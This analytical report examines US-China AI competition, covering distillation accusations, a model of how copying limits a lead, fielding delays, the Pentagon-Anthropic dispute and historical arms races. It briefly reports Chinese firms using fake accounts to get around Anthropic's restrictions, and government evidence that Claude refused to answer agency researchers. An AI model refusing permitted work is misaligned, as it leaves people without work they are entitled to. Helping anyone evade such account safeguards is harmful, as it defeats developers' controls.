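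China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", and in September, after several American agencies had issued a joint advisory, its Commerce Ministry called them groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

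Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) develops the charge of double standards. Its main example is Cursor, an American programming tool, which launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor admitted this after outside developers found Kimi's name in the software. The example shows that copying goes in both directions, but the two cases differ. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese companies used fake accounts to get around its restrictions. The Chinese replies mostly defend distillation as a technique and say little about the accounts.

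### How much distillation explains

Even if every accusation is true, that would not show that Chinese models are good because of copying. The Fudan analysis argues that distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot transfer the network's design or the engineering that makes it efficient to run, and that Chinese developers have made many of their own advances in those areas. Fedasiuk largely agrees. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and expects that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. IAPS adds that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what a student has already learned, and do not always improve the student.

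The best test of how much copying helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. Outsiders can't do this, according to CNAS, because they have neither the starting model nor either set of data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that programming skill is easier to copy or that Chinese companies care more about it.

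CNAS also argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to run such campaigns if the campaigns did not benefit them. That is a fair reason to think copying helps, but a campaign costing a few million dollars could be worthwhile even if it helped only a little.

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Zhipu depended on copying enough that losing it delayed the model by at least several weeks. However, the evidence is one anonymous source, and Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

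A new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres also took effect on 19 November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation and limits on computing affect different stages of training. The safeguards mainly slow post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so delay intermediate releases. The limits mainly affect pretraining, in which a new flagship model acquires its basic abilities. The person familiar with Moonshot's operations expected major releases to come more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if the company lost all its overseas computing. Computing power may therefore matter more than copying for the largest models, but the Moonshot forecast covers only one company and comes from someone with an interest in the outcome.

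### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. According to Just Security, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, though this is a slightly different comparison because some Chinese models are closed and some open models are not Chinese. Uren reports that DeepSeek estimated its own V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months.

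These figures depend on the tests used. The White House memorandum suggests that copied models tend to do well on well-known benchmarks. If developers train a model to do well on those benchmarks, its measured lag will be shorter than its lag on an unpublished military task. An army can measure the lag on its own work by giving both models a task such as summarising a thousand intercepted messages whose contents its analysts already know.

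Open releases also help states that could never run a distillation campaign or train a frontier model, as long as they have enough hardware. If open models reach a given ability four months after the leading closed model, the leader can expect to keep that ability from everyone else for roughly four months.

China may restrict this flow itself. In October its commerce ministry and its science and technology ministry proposed adding AI models to the list of export-controlled technologies, and exporters already have to register transfers covered by the draft rules. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. If publishing weights counts, other states could lose access to future Chinese models while the PLA kept its access.

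### A simple model of the lead

Copying limits how large a lead can become, because a larger lead leaves the rival more to copy. Let G be the leader's lead in points on some test. Each month the leader gains r points on the rival through faster research, and copying closes a share s of the gap:

G(next month) = G + r - s·G

The lead stops changing when research adds as much as copying removes, that is, when r = s·G, so it settles at G = r/s. With r = 1 and s = 0.2, it settles at 5 points. A 10-point lead would shrink, because copying would remove 2 points a month and research would add only 1. A 2-point lead would grow, because copying would remove only 0.4 points a month.

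Safeguards against distillation reduce s. The table shows what happens if the lead starts at 5 points, r stays at 1, and s changes.

| Share of the gap copied each month | Lead after a year | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 8.6 points | 10 points |
| 5% | 11.9 points | 20 points |
| 0% | 17 points | grows without limit |

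Halving the rate of copying eventually doubles the lead, but the lead has not yet doubled after a year. Limits on a rival's computing power mainly affect r, by slowing the rival's own research. They may also reduce s, because training a student model on the collected answers requires chips.

The model also shows why a measured lag can't settle the dispute about copying. Suppose the leader improves by 3 points a month. A rival that does no research of its own and closes 25 percent of the gap each month will end up 12 points behind, or four months of the leader's progress. A rival whose own research adds 2 points a month will end up equally far behind if it copies only about 8 percent of the gap. The same four-month lag could therefore belong to a rival that gets all of its progress from copying or to one that gets only about a third of it that way.

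The leader can also withhold its best model for a while, which the formula leaves out. If the leader improves by 3 points a month and withholds each model for one month, the rival always copies a month-old model, and the lead grows by 3 points. Elbaum proposes a similar approach for the Pentagon, which would pay companies for exclusive early access to important new models. This would build on an executive order that lets the government see some of them up to 30 days before release. The extra month helps only if forces can start using the model in that time.

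The formula also treats s as constant. In practice, a rival copies quickly when a company releases a model with useful new skills, and hardly at all once the company closes the rival's accounts. The rival may copy programming well and other skills badly, so a single score doesn't show where the leader is still ahead. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the leader learns from the rival, as Cursor did. If the rival's own research became faster than the leader's, r would be negative, and the rival would move ahead and have nothing left to gain by copying.

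### From commercial models to the PLA

Copied or openly released capabilities matter to this competition only if armed forces use them, and there is good evidence that the PLA wants to. IAPS summarises a CSET analysis of over 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which found that the Chinese military was actively seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models, in its operations. The requests don't show what the PLA received or how well it worked. They also predate R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, so they can't show how much the PLA wanted that model or later ones.

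The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, has documented dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models, according to Just Security. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. The unit's work consists largely of writing persuasive text, which a commercial language model can do with little adaptation.

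Finding targets requires more work. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that models built for one narrow military purpose do better at it than general models. Companies that sell general models to armed forces therefore train them further on military data. A copy of an American model would not make up for the PLA's lack of combat footage. Even so, the paper argues that controls on weights will do little to stop the spread of military AI, because people can extract a model's abilities through its outputs and the commercial models beneath many military systems are available to everyone.

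No public evidence shows that a particular ability passed from an American model through a Chinese company to a PLA system. DeepSeek, the company with the best-documented military customers, accounted for under 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported. OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek but has not given a comparable count. It is plausible that the PLA has benefited from distillation, but DeepSeek's own research might have given it a similar model anyway.

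### Whether models are easier to imitate than weapons

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex that imitating them now takes long experience and a large industrial base, which spies cannot steal. They were disputing the assumption, held by many scholars, that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying the leader. Before 1914, Germany followed Britain's *Dreadnought* with similar battleships within a few years. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite extensive espionage and modern communications. The American F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that the J-20 performed as well.

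General-purpose models seem to be an exception, with a lag of four to seven months rather than twelve years. One reason is that a rival learns little about how to make a fighter's engine by watching it fly, but can use a model's answers to train another model. Training a new model also takes far less time than designing, testing and manufacturing an aircraft.

Part of their argument still holds, though. DeepSeek and Moonshot can use Claude's answers because they employ skilled researchers and already train large models themselves. A country without such companies could collect the same answers but would have no good model of its own to train on them, so it would have to wait for an open release.

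The argument also holds better for a complete military system than for the model inside it. Elbaum, among those most worried about distillation, accepts that a frontier model gives an advantage only after the armed forces have integrated and tested it. He expects fresh data from the theatre of war to matter most once rivals have similar models. For example, Russia can't query Ukraine's recognition models over the internet, as MiniMax allegedly did with Claude, and even a captured copy would be of little use to Russian drones, which have to find Ukrainian vehicles rather than Russian ones.

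## When a better model gives a military advantage

A state can have the best model in the world and still fight with a worse one than its rival, because months pass between finishing a model and getting it to the forces. During this fielding delay, people have to approve the model's security, test it, connect it to sensors or weapons and train its users. How much of a lead in development survives depends on both sides' delays:

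fielded lead = development lead - (leader's fielding delay - rival's fielding delay)

Suppose the leader completes a model in January and the rival completes an equally good one four months later, in May. The leader takes nine months to field its model, so its forces get it in October. The rival takes four months, so its forces get theirs in September. The fielded lead is 4 - (9 - 4) = -1 month, so the leader in development is one month behind in the field.

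| Development lead | Leader's delay | Rival's delay | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 months | 4 months | -1 month |
| 8 months | 9 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |

In this example, doubling the development lead gains the leader four months, while cutting its delay from nine months to one gains it eight.

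The formula covers a single model, but forces keep using a model until the next one arrives, so how often they update also matters. If developers improve their models steadily, the average age of a model in use is the fielding delay plus half the time between updates. Suppose both sides take four months to field a model, but the leader updates once a year and the rival once a month. The leader's models are then 10 months old on average and the rival's 4.5 months, so a leader who is four months ahead in development is on average 1.5 months behind in the field.

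### The Pentagon's 30-day target

American delays in fielding new models have sometimes been very long. Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its cloud service for top-secret government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. With an 18-month delay and a seven-month development lead, the United States would field comparable models later than any rival that took less than 11 months to field its own.

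In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, set out to remove most of this delay. In the memorandum, Pete Hegseth orders the department's AI office to get suppliers' latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. He makes this a primary criterion for buying models and wants forces at every level to be able to keep updating them.

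The 30 days start at public release, so the fielding delay also includes any time the company spends testing a finished model before release. If testing takes two months, the total delay is three months, and a seven-month development lead leaves the United States at least four months ahead, however quickly the rival fields its own model.

Hegseth also wants to remove what he calls blockers, including testing and certification policies that slow fielding. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify this within seven days, and a monthly board can waive requirements that are not in statute. Some of the testing and certification policies may only cause delay, but a team looking for disguises that defeat a new recognition model could easily need most of the 30 days. If it skips the search, the forces get a newer model whose weaknesses the enemy may find first.

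The strategy's most visible product is GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that the department was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok by September. The platform had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a later figure, but it is weekly, so it doesn't show how much daily use has grown since June.

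By these numbers, access spread quickly, but they do not cover what people used the models for. The department also appears not to have published how often it meets the 30-day target.

### When a good enough model is enough

Grossman and Goldman think armed forces should seek "analytic superiority", an advantage in the whole process that turns data into military results, instead of racing to deploy the newest models. They consider a good enough model in the right system more valuable than a better one still in the laboratory.

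Their framework has four parts: a strategy for choosing what to work on, the computing infrastructure, the models, and the operations that use them. A project can fail at any of these. The data used to train a model may be unavailable when soldiers need to run it, the laboratory may never hand the model over, or nobody may train the users. If projects have to pass three such stages, with a 70 percent chance at each, about a third reach the forces.

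One example is a system the National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepted communications, raid reports and satellite images, and processed the data in Iraq itself. Soldiers received information in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks. Much of this gain came from processing the data locally and combining many sources, and would have been possible without a better model.

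Grossman and Goldman criticise Hegseth's January memorandum for concentrating on computing power and the "latest and greatest" models. They say it has no strategy for deciding which uses of AI would bring the greatest advantage over an enemy, and no framework for turning experiments into routine use. This is somewhat harsh, since Hegseth names seven priority projects, orders monthly demonstrations of progress and tells every service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to lead AI integration. But he does not explain why these seven projects matter most against a particular enemy, so the criticism about strategy is stronger than the one about routine use.

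The claim that a working, deployed model always beats a better one in the laboratory is almost true by definition. How much an army gains by replacing a deployed model with a better one depends on what else limits its operations. Suppose 200 enemy vehicles are in range each day and the army has enough shells to attack 50. A model that finds 60 percent of the vehicles gives gunners 120 targets, and one that finds 80 percent gives them 160. The better model lets them choose more valuable targets but does not increase the number of strikes. If the army had enough shells for 200 attacks, the better model would add 40 strikes a day.

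Accuracy matters much more when a single failure is disastrous. Suppose ten missiles approach a warship whose software stops each one 90 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the ship has a 35 percent chance of stopping all ten. At 95 percent per missile the chance is 60 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. A model accurate enough to find trucks may therefore be far too inaccurate to defend a ship.

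### Jamming, image tracking and fibre-optic cables

The drone war in Ukraine shows how quickly an advantage from software can disappear. In 2024 Ukraine got around Russian jamming with software that keeps tracking a marked target after the radio link is lost. According to Grossman and Goldman, expensive weapons had used this technique since the 1970s. It has since become available for cheap drones. Auterion, an American startup, worked with the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone to mass-produce drones with such software.

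Grossman and Goldman write that Russia regained an advantage in 2025 by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables. As it flies, the drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries video to the pilot and commands back. There is no radio link to jam, so the pilot can steer the drone until impact.

The cable gave Russian pilots the same protection against jamming as Ukraine's tracking software, but without a recognition model. The software still worked as well as before. A model's military value therefore depends on the other side's best alternative, which may be hardware.

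The hit rates that CSIS collected allow a rough estimate of the effect. At their midpoints, drones with software hit their targets five times as often as drones flown by ordinary pilots. If a cable let ordinary pilots hit as often as highly skilled ones, drones with software would hit only about 1.9 times as often as drones with a cable. That is an assumption, because nobody appears to have published comparable hit rates for cable-guided drones.

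Hardware solutions have limits too. The spool uses weight that could have gone to explosives, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, usually to a few tens of kilometres at most. Ukraine also built its own fibre-guided drones, so Russia did not have the advantage to itself for long.

Ukraine's Hornet drones find their own targets far beyond the reach of these cables. To do this they need a model that recognises vehicles, which is one reason Ukraine has its data platforms. Software may therefore have regained an advantage at long range, while a cable remains a good substitute near the front. Public evidence up to December 2026 does not show which side is ahead overall.

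### Data, judgement and adoption

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a more general account in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They describe machine learning as a form of prediction, in the broad sense of using available information to fill in missing information. A military decision also requires data, action, and judgement about which outcomes matter and which risks are acceptable. As machines make prediction easier, data and human judgement become more valuable because both determine whether a prediction is useful.

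| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Machines can take over the decision | People and machines work together |
| Poor data | Automation is premature | People should decide |

A better model will probably help an army predict which trucks will break down, because the army has records of thousands of earlier breakdowns and everyone agrees that it should repair the trucks before they fail. A better model may add very little when a government wants to know whether a rival will back down in a crisis, because there are few comparable cases and the government's own ministers may disagree about how much risk to accept.

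Paul Scharre gave Rodriguez the example of VRYAN, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to send reports whether or not they had learned anything, so the system relied on worthless information. Combining those reports more accurately would not have corrected them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to respond by attacking data and creating situations where it is unclear what to do, so their argument is compatible with what happened to the Avengers team's road-camera models. But they wrote before language models became widely used. These models can handle many tasks for which an army has little labelled data, so data is probably good enough for more tasks than it was in 2022. For example, a language model can summarise an unusual report, although deciding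 what to do about the report still requires judgement.

Scharre reaches a similar conclusion from the history of tanks and aircraft. He told Rodriguez that getting a technology first, or even having the best version, usually matters less than finding the best way to use it. He therefore sees the contest with China as one of adoption. In October 2025, before the January strategy, he estimated that AI took up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget, or about $8.5 billion of $850 billion. This suggests that the armed forces had not yet reorganised around AI.

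MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes adoption on a small scale. A Pentagon team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell built an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, then enlisted the cyber officers to help spread it. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the team, says developers have to go where the soldiers are and understand their work. The time saving is his own figure and does not show whether the results were as good as before, but it suggests how much an army can gain from models it already has.

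Better models can make adoption easier, though. If seven out of eight alarms are false, soldiers will soon ignore the model, however well their commanders have prepared them.

### Why cyber operations could be different

Cyber operations offer the strongest case that a better model gives a military advantage. An attacker can use a new model against computers immediately, without fitting it into a drone or moving it to the front. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyber operations because software is AI's native environment. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called Anthropic's Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch vulnerabilities (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

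A small difference in model quality could matter a great deal. Suppose a network has 100 exploitable flaws, and the defender's model finds 80 of them. If the defender patches all 80, an attacker whose model finds only those flaws, or fewer of them, has no way in. An attacker whose model finds those 80 and five more has five ways in, and may need only one.

But the example works only if the defender installs the patches. If it patches 90 percent of the flaws it finds, eight known flaws remain, and even an attacker with the same model can use them. Many organisations take weeks or months to update their systems, so an older model may be enough to break into them, and the best model is most valuable against defenders that patch quickly and thoroughly.

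Grossman and Goldman point out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same long-standing vulnerabilities that Mythos found. This weakens the claim that only a frontier model could have found them. How much it weakens the claim depends on the help the smaller models had, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

The lead may also be brief. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. That could still be long enough to break into an enemy's networks and leave hidden access that could outlast the model's advantage. Frontier models could therefore be decisive in a cyber campaign even if they make little difference to artillery. Whether a successful cyber campaign would then decide a war depends on what the intruder can disable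 and how quickly the defender can repair it.

### Depending on a supplier

A military that buys its best models from private companies can lose access to them for reasons unrelated to the enemy, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, where the department used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

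Anthropic wanted its contracts to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. It objected to the surveillance because AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a complete picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work together to improve reliability.

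The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, the standard that the January memorandum set for all AI contracts. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement, according to Common Dreams. The government argued that a company should not decide what the armed forces may do. Officials also feared that a model might refuse instructions during an operation and that people would die as a result.

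If both sides meant what they said, neither exception ruled out anything the Pentagon planned to do, and the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits. But the limits had caused some friction. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

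In actions on 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the California court ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the second case did not require hostile intent. The judges found it enough that how Anthropic trained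 the model could constrain military operations, even if the company could not alter the model after deployment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement.

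The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. By 10 September, 90 percent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Moving that much work therefore took up to six months, longer than the four-month lead in the example above. American forces did not necessarily lose six months of capability, because Claude remained in use during the change and the replacements may have been equally good.

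An army can prepare for such a break by using several suppliers and building systems in which one model can replace another, as Hegseth's memorandum requires. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. No supplier could then withdraw the model, but it would be several months behind the best.

### The PLA's incentives and obstacles

The PLA has strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that war would become increasingly "intelligent", and PLA procurement requests show demand for AI in practice as well as in doctrine. Software that recommends decisions would also be attractive to the PLA because few of its officers have combat experience, and Chinese military writers have complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or deal with the unexpected.

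Chinese suppliers are less likely to withhold models from the military, because they would find it very hard to refuse the PLA publicly, let alone take the defence ministry to court. This makes the supply of models more dependable, but it also leaves fewer people able to object if a model is not reliable enough for a weapon.

CSET researcher Sam Bresnick described the difficulties China faces in *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*, published in Foreign Affairs in December 2024. He had earlier reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles in which defence experts discussed military AI. The experts worried about collecting and managing military data, about sensors and communications that an enemy could disrupt, and about testing systems well enough to trust them. The articles are useful evidence because Chinese experts wrote them for Chinese readers, but they are old by the standards of this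 field. Bresnick's essay appeared just before DeepSeek released R1, and better language models may have made some tasks easier without providing the missing combat data.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument also suggests that inexperienced officers have the most to gain from a model's advice but are the least able to tell when it is wrong. PLA Daily has called for war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice, which suggests that the PLA knows this. The American armed forces have more combat experience and operational data, but both come mostly from wars against much weaker enemies and would help less against China.

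None of this shows how long the PLA takes to field a new model, and without that figure nobody can calculate America's lead over China in fielded models. A PLA unit could install an open-weight DeepSeek model on its own computers within days of its release, but teaching commanders when to rely on it could take years.

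## What past races in weapon quality suggest

Nobody can calculate how far American models lead Chinese ones in the field, but historians know how earlier races in weapon quality turned out. Drawing on those races, Huntington argued in 1958 that a qualitative race, in which states replace their weapons with better ones, is less likely to end in war than a quantitative race, in which they add more of the same. If he was right, competition over models is one of the safer kinds of arms race.

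### Why Huntington thought qualitative races were safer

Huntington starts with races in numbers. The side with more money and determination pulls ahead, and the other side can rarely catch up. A state that sees itself falling behind for good may decide to fight while it still has a chance.

A new type of weapon makes older weapons less valuable, so both sides start again nearly even. Huntington compares a quantitative race to a marathon and a qualitative one to a series of hundred-yard dashes. The faster new types arrive, the less time either side has to build a lead in any of them.

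He also expects rivals to develop the same weapon at about the same time. Before 1914, private firms did much of the development and sold to any interested state. Governments later took over more of the research and kept it secret, but separate laboratories working on the same problem still tended to find the same answer. The Soviet Union developed an atomic bomb four years after the United States and tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the Americans. A new weapon also takes years to go from design to mass production, which gives the rival time to hear about it and start its own programme.

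Huntington's next step is that equality makes war less likely. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he assumes it more than he defends it, and some of his own evidence suggests otherwise. When their naval race ended in the mid-1860s, Britain and France returned to a ratio of about three British ships to two French ones, and both accepted it for another twenty years.

His last premise is that a race in numbers burdens the public more than a race in quality. A race in numbers takes more and more money and men out of civilian life. To make people accept this, governments stir up hostility towards the rival, until a war seems no worse than continuing the race. In a qualitative race, the main choice is between old weapons and new ones, so spending need not rise. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden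 ships. It also fell from £35.5 million to £32.2 million between 1903–04 and 1908–09, the years in which Britain introduced the battleship *Dreadnought*. But spending rose after the period in the second example. By 1913 Britain and Germany were both building such ships in large numbers, and British naval spending had passed £40 million.

### What the record shows

Twelve of the thirteen races on Huntington's list had ended when he wrote. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987 and added a classification of each race, based on the judgement of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. Counting the races by type gives some support to Huntington:

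| Type of race | Number completed | Ended in war |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative only | 6 | 4 |
| At least partly qualitative | 6 | 1 |

The sample is even smaller than it looks, because four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War, and the fifth in the First. The table also counts the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war. If that race is counted as ending in war, the second row's count becomes two out of six.

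The classification is also open to dispute. *The arms race* (2012), a chapter in a Cambridge history of war, argues that the quarter-century before 1914 saw more technical innovation in weapons than any earlier period, so calling the land race of those years purely quantitative leaves out that innovation. The chapter also concludes that the race did not lead directly to war.

Even a clear pattern would leave the cause uncertain. An editor's note in the 1987 reprint suggests that a state expecting to fight soon buys more of the weapons it already has, because nothing else will be ready in time, while a state expecting years of peace can pursue long research. If so, the expectation of war determines the kind of race, and moving a rivalry from numbers to quality would not make it safer.

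In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, Jennings (1974) tested Huntington's argument on the one race still going on. Jennings, a US Army colonel at the National War College, first defined both kinds of race numerically. In a quantitative race, one side's arms had to grow by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years or more, and the other side had to match the increase soon afterwards. In a qualitative race, new forms of weapon had to replace old ones every five years on average. He then charted defence spending, troop numbers, nuclear forces and American opinion polls from 1945 to 1973.

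Jennings found an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and possibly a milder one from 1961 to 1968. Overall, the competition became more qualitative, and tension fell. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. He concluded that the evidence gave Huntington "qualified support".

His main qualification was that other things could explain the calm. The Soviet Union had to move forces to its border with China, and each superpower knew that the other could destroy it. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so fear of destruction may restrain them whatever kind of race they are in.

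He also treated rising fear as one of the signs of a quantitative race, so it is partly true by definition that the qualitative years were less fearful. He counted six revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear forces in 28 years, or one every 4.7 years. But the table behind this count lists six generations of weapon, which makes only five replacements, or one every 5.6 years, so the race just misses his own threshold.

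### Steamships, ironclads and the *Dreadnought*

The naval race between Britain and France from 1841 to the mid-1860s is Huntington's best example of a weaker state gaining a lead through innovation. France could not match Britain's sailing fleet, so it built new kinds of ship. In 1850 it launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun warship driven by a steam-powered propeller, and Britain had nothing as good until it launched the *Agamemnon* two years later. In 1858 France laid down its first four ironclads, ships with iron armour, and it launched the first of them 13 months before Britain launched its own first ironclad.

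| Date | Ships counted | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing ships of the line | 73 | 45 |
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | 29 |
| 1861 | Steam battleships afloat | 53 | 35 |
| May 1861 | Ironclads built or being built | 7 | 15 |
| February 1863 | Ironclads ready for action | 4 | 4 |
| 1866 | Ironclads | 19 | 13 |

France had matched Britain in steamships by 1858 but had fallen behind by 1861. In ironclads, France was equal or ahead from 1860 to 1865, partly because the British Admiralty kept building wooden ships. In 1861 the Admiralty asked for more money for timber than ever before. But Britain had far more coal, iron and shipyards, and once it decided to build ironclads it soon outbuilt France. By 1866 the ratio was again about three to two in Britain's favour, and the British ships had heavier guns.

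Oddly, France chose a race that depended on materials it was short of. It usually had twice as much timber in its dockyards as Britain and less coal and iron, so it would have been better placed in a long race between wooden ships. Huntington thinks France accepted the long-term disadvantage for the prospect of quick success. A weaker state can gain a lead by innovating first, but it will probably lose that lead if the stronger state has more of what the new weapon requires. AI models require chips, electricity, researchers and suitable data.

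Britain's late start was partly deliberate. The Royal Navy's traditional rule was never to introduce anything that would make its own ships obsolete, but to be ready to outbuild any rival that did. The rule made sense for the navy with the largest fleet to protect from obsolescence, as long as it could catch up before a war began.

Admiral Sir John Fisher reversed the rule when he proposed a battleship armed almost entirely with big guns. The *Dreadnought* made every earlier battleship much less valuable, and Britain had more of those than anyone. Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany 28, by one British expert's count. Germany had 26 older battleships to Britain's 63, or 41 percent as many. By 1908 Germany had authorised nine dreadnoughts to Britain's twelve, or 75 percent as many.

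Huntington still thinks Fisher was right to move first. Other navies had considered similar ships since 1903, and the United States authorised two in March 1905, so Britain's old fleet would have become obsolete even if it had waited. By moving first, Britain avoided falling behind as it had in the 1860s. In the eight years after 1905, Germany never had more than 64 percent of Britain's strength in dreadnoughts.

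A state that leads in AI models has less reason to follow Britain's old rule. Replacing old weights with new ones costs almost nothing, so the state has no large stock of models to protect. But an armed service that owns many ships, tanks and aircraft may still resist cheap autonomous drones, for the same reason the Admiralty kept buying timber.

### The radio beams of 1940

In 1940 German bombers found British cities at night by radio. In the simplest system, called Knickebein, a transmitter on the continent sent a narrow beam across the target. A pilot heard dots if he drifted to one side of the beam and dashes if he drifted to the other, and on course the two merged into a steady tone. A second beam crossed the first near the target to show the crew where to drop the bombs. The aircraft received the signals on the radio set they already carried for landing in bad weather, so when British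 engineers examined a captured bomber, they noticed only that the set was much more sensitive than landing required.

R. V. Jones, a young physicist in British air intelligence, worked out the Knickebein system from such clues. He explained it to Churchill on 21 June 1940, and a British aircraft found the beams that night. The British first jammed them with converted hospital equipment and then with transmitters that sent dashes of their own. When the mass raids on London began in September, 11 weeks after that flight, German crews could no longer rely on Knickebein.

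Germany already had a more precise system, X-Gerät, which a specialist unit used to mark targets for other bombers. On 14 November that unit led the raid on Coventry. British jammers were operating, but they sent a tone of 1,500 cycles a second. The German receivers were built to pass 2,000, so a filter removed much of the interference. Engineers found the mistake by examining equipment from a bomber that had come down on the Dorset coast about a week before the raid. The night of the raid was clear and moonlit, so even correct jamming might not have saved the city. Early in 1941 Germany turned to a third system, Y-Gerät, which measured each bomber's distance by radio. This time the British were ready almost from the start, and used the BBC's idle television transmitter in London to falsify the measurements.

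Much of this account comes from Jones's memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978), which describes work he had every reason to be proud of. The sequence of events is well established, but historians agree less on how many bombs the jamming diverted.

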